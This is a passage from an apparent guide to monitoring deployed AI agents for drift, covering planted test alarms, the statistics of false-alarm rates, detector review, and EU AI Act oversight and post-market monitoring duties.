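To test a drift alarm, the operator can feed records of past or simulated drift into a copy of an agent's score stream. This tests every step from the detector to the engineer's decision. Sending the engineer a ready-made alarm is easier but tests only the engineer's response. In both cases, the system should reveal the test before the engineer rolls back a healthy agent.

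Even with planted alarms, a team learns its success rate slowly. If it responds correctly to 11 of 12 in a year, its true success rate could be anywhere between about 62% and almost 100%. At two hours each, the tests would also take 24 of the 52 hours the engineer has for drift alarms. Tests that end once the engineer has identified the problem would take less time.

Planted alarms may improve the engineer's attention. With six real drifts and 12 false alarms a year, a third of the alarms deserve a full investigation. Adding 12 planted alarms raises that share to 60% and gives the engineer more practice in recognizing drift. The benefit disappears if the engineer can easily tell which alarms are planted, for example because they always arrive on the first of the month. The operator should exclude planted alarms when calculating the detector's precision.

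Teams should review each detector regularly and repair or retire those whose alarms never lead to action. But a count of false alarms can be misleading when there are few alarms. After 20 alarms without a real problem, the share of real ones could still be as high as 14%. If an investigation costs $200 and an ignored drift costs $10,000, investigating is worthwhile as long as more than about 2% of alarms are real. It would take almost 150 false alarms in a row to show that the share is lower.

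For rare but serious drift, a planted test is a better guide. A detector that misses realistic examples is useless, whatever its history. If it catches them but produces too many false alarms, the operator can add a second check or move its results to a weekly list. A retired detector can keep running silently for some months so the team can see whether it would have caught a problem that the others missed. With 200 agents, the operator can also copy the Melbourne design and withdraw an alarm from one randomly chosen group after another.

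### Duties under European law

The law requires some agents to be monitored. The EU's AI Act places special duties on "high-risk" systems, including many used in recruitment, education and credit decisions. The shop's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's capabilities and limits, monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A provider who counts on a person to answer alarms therefore has to consider whether that person can realistically do so.

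Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers to set up and document a monitoring system for the period after an AI system goes on the market. The monitoring must be proportionate to the risks and follow a written plan. Providers must collect and analyze performance data throughout the AI system's lifetime to check that it still complies with the Act. A drift alarm can supply part of this evidence, but the duty also covers problems that were present from the start, which would not register as drift.

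According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the high-risk duties. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems with listed uses such as recruitment, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Neither article sets a maximum false-alarm rate or response time, so providers will have to choose their own limits and be able to justify them.
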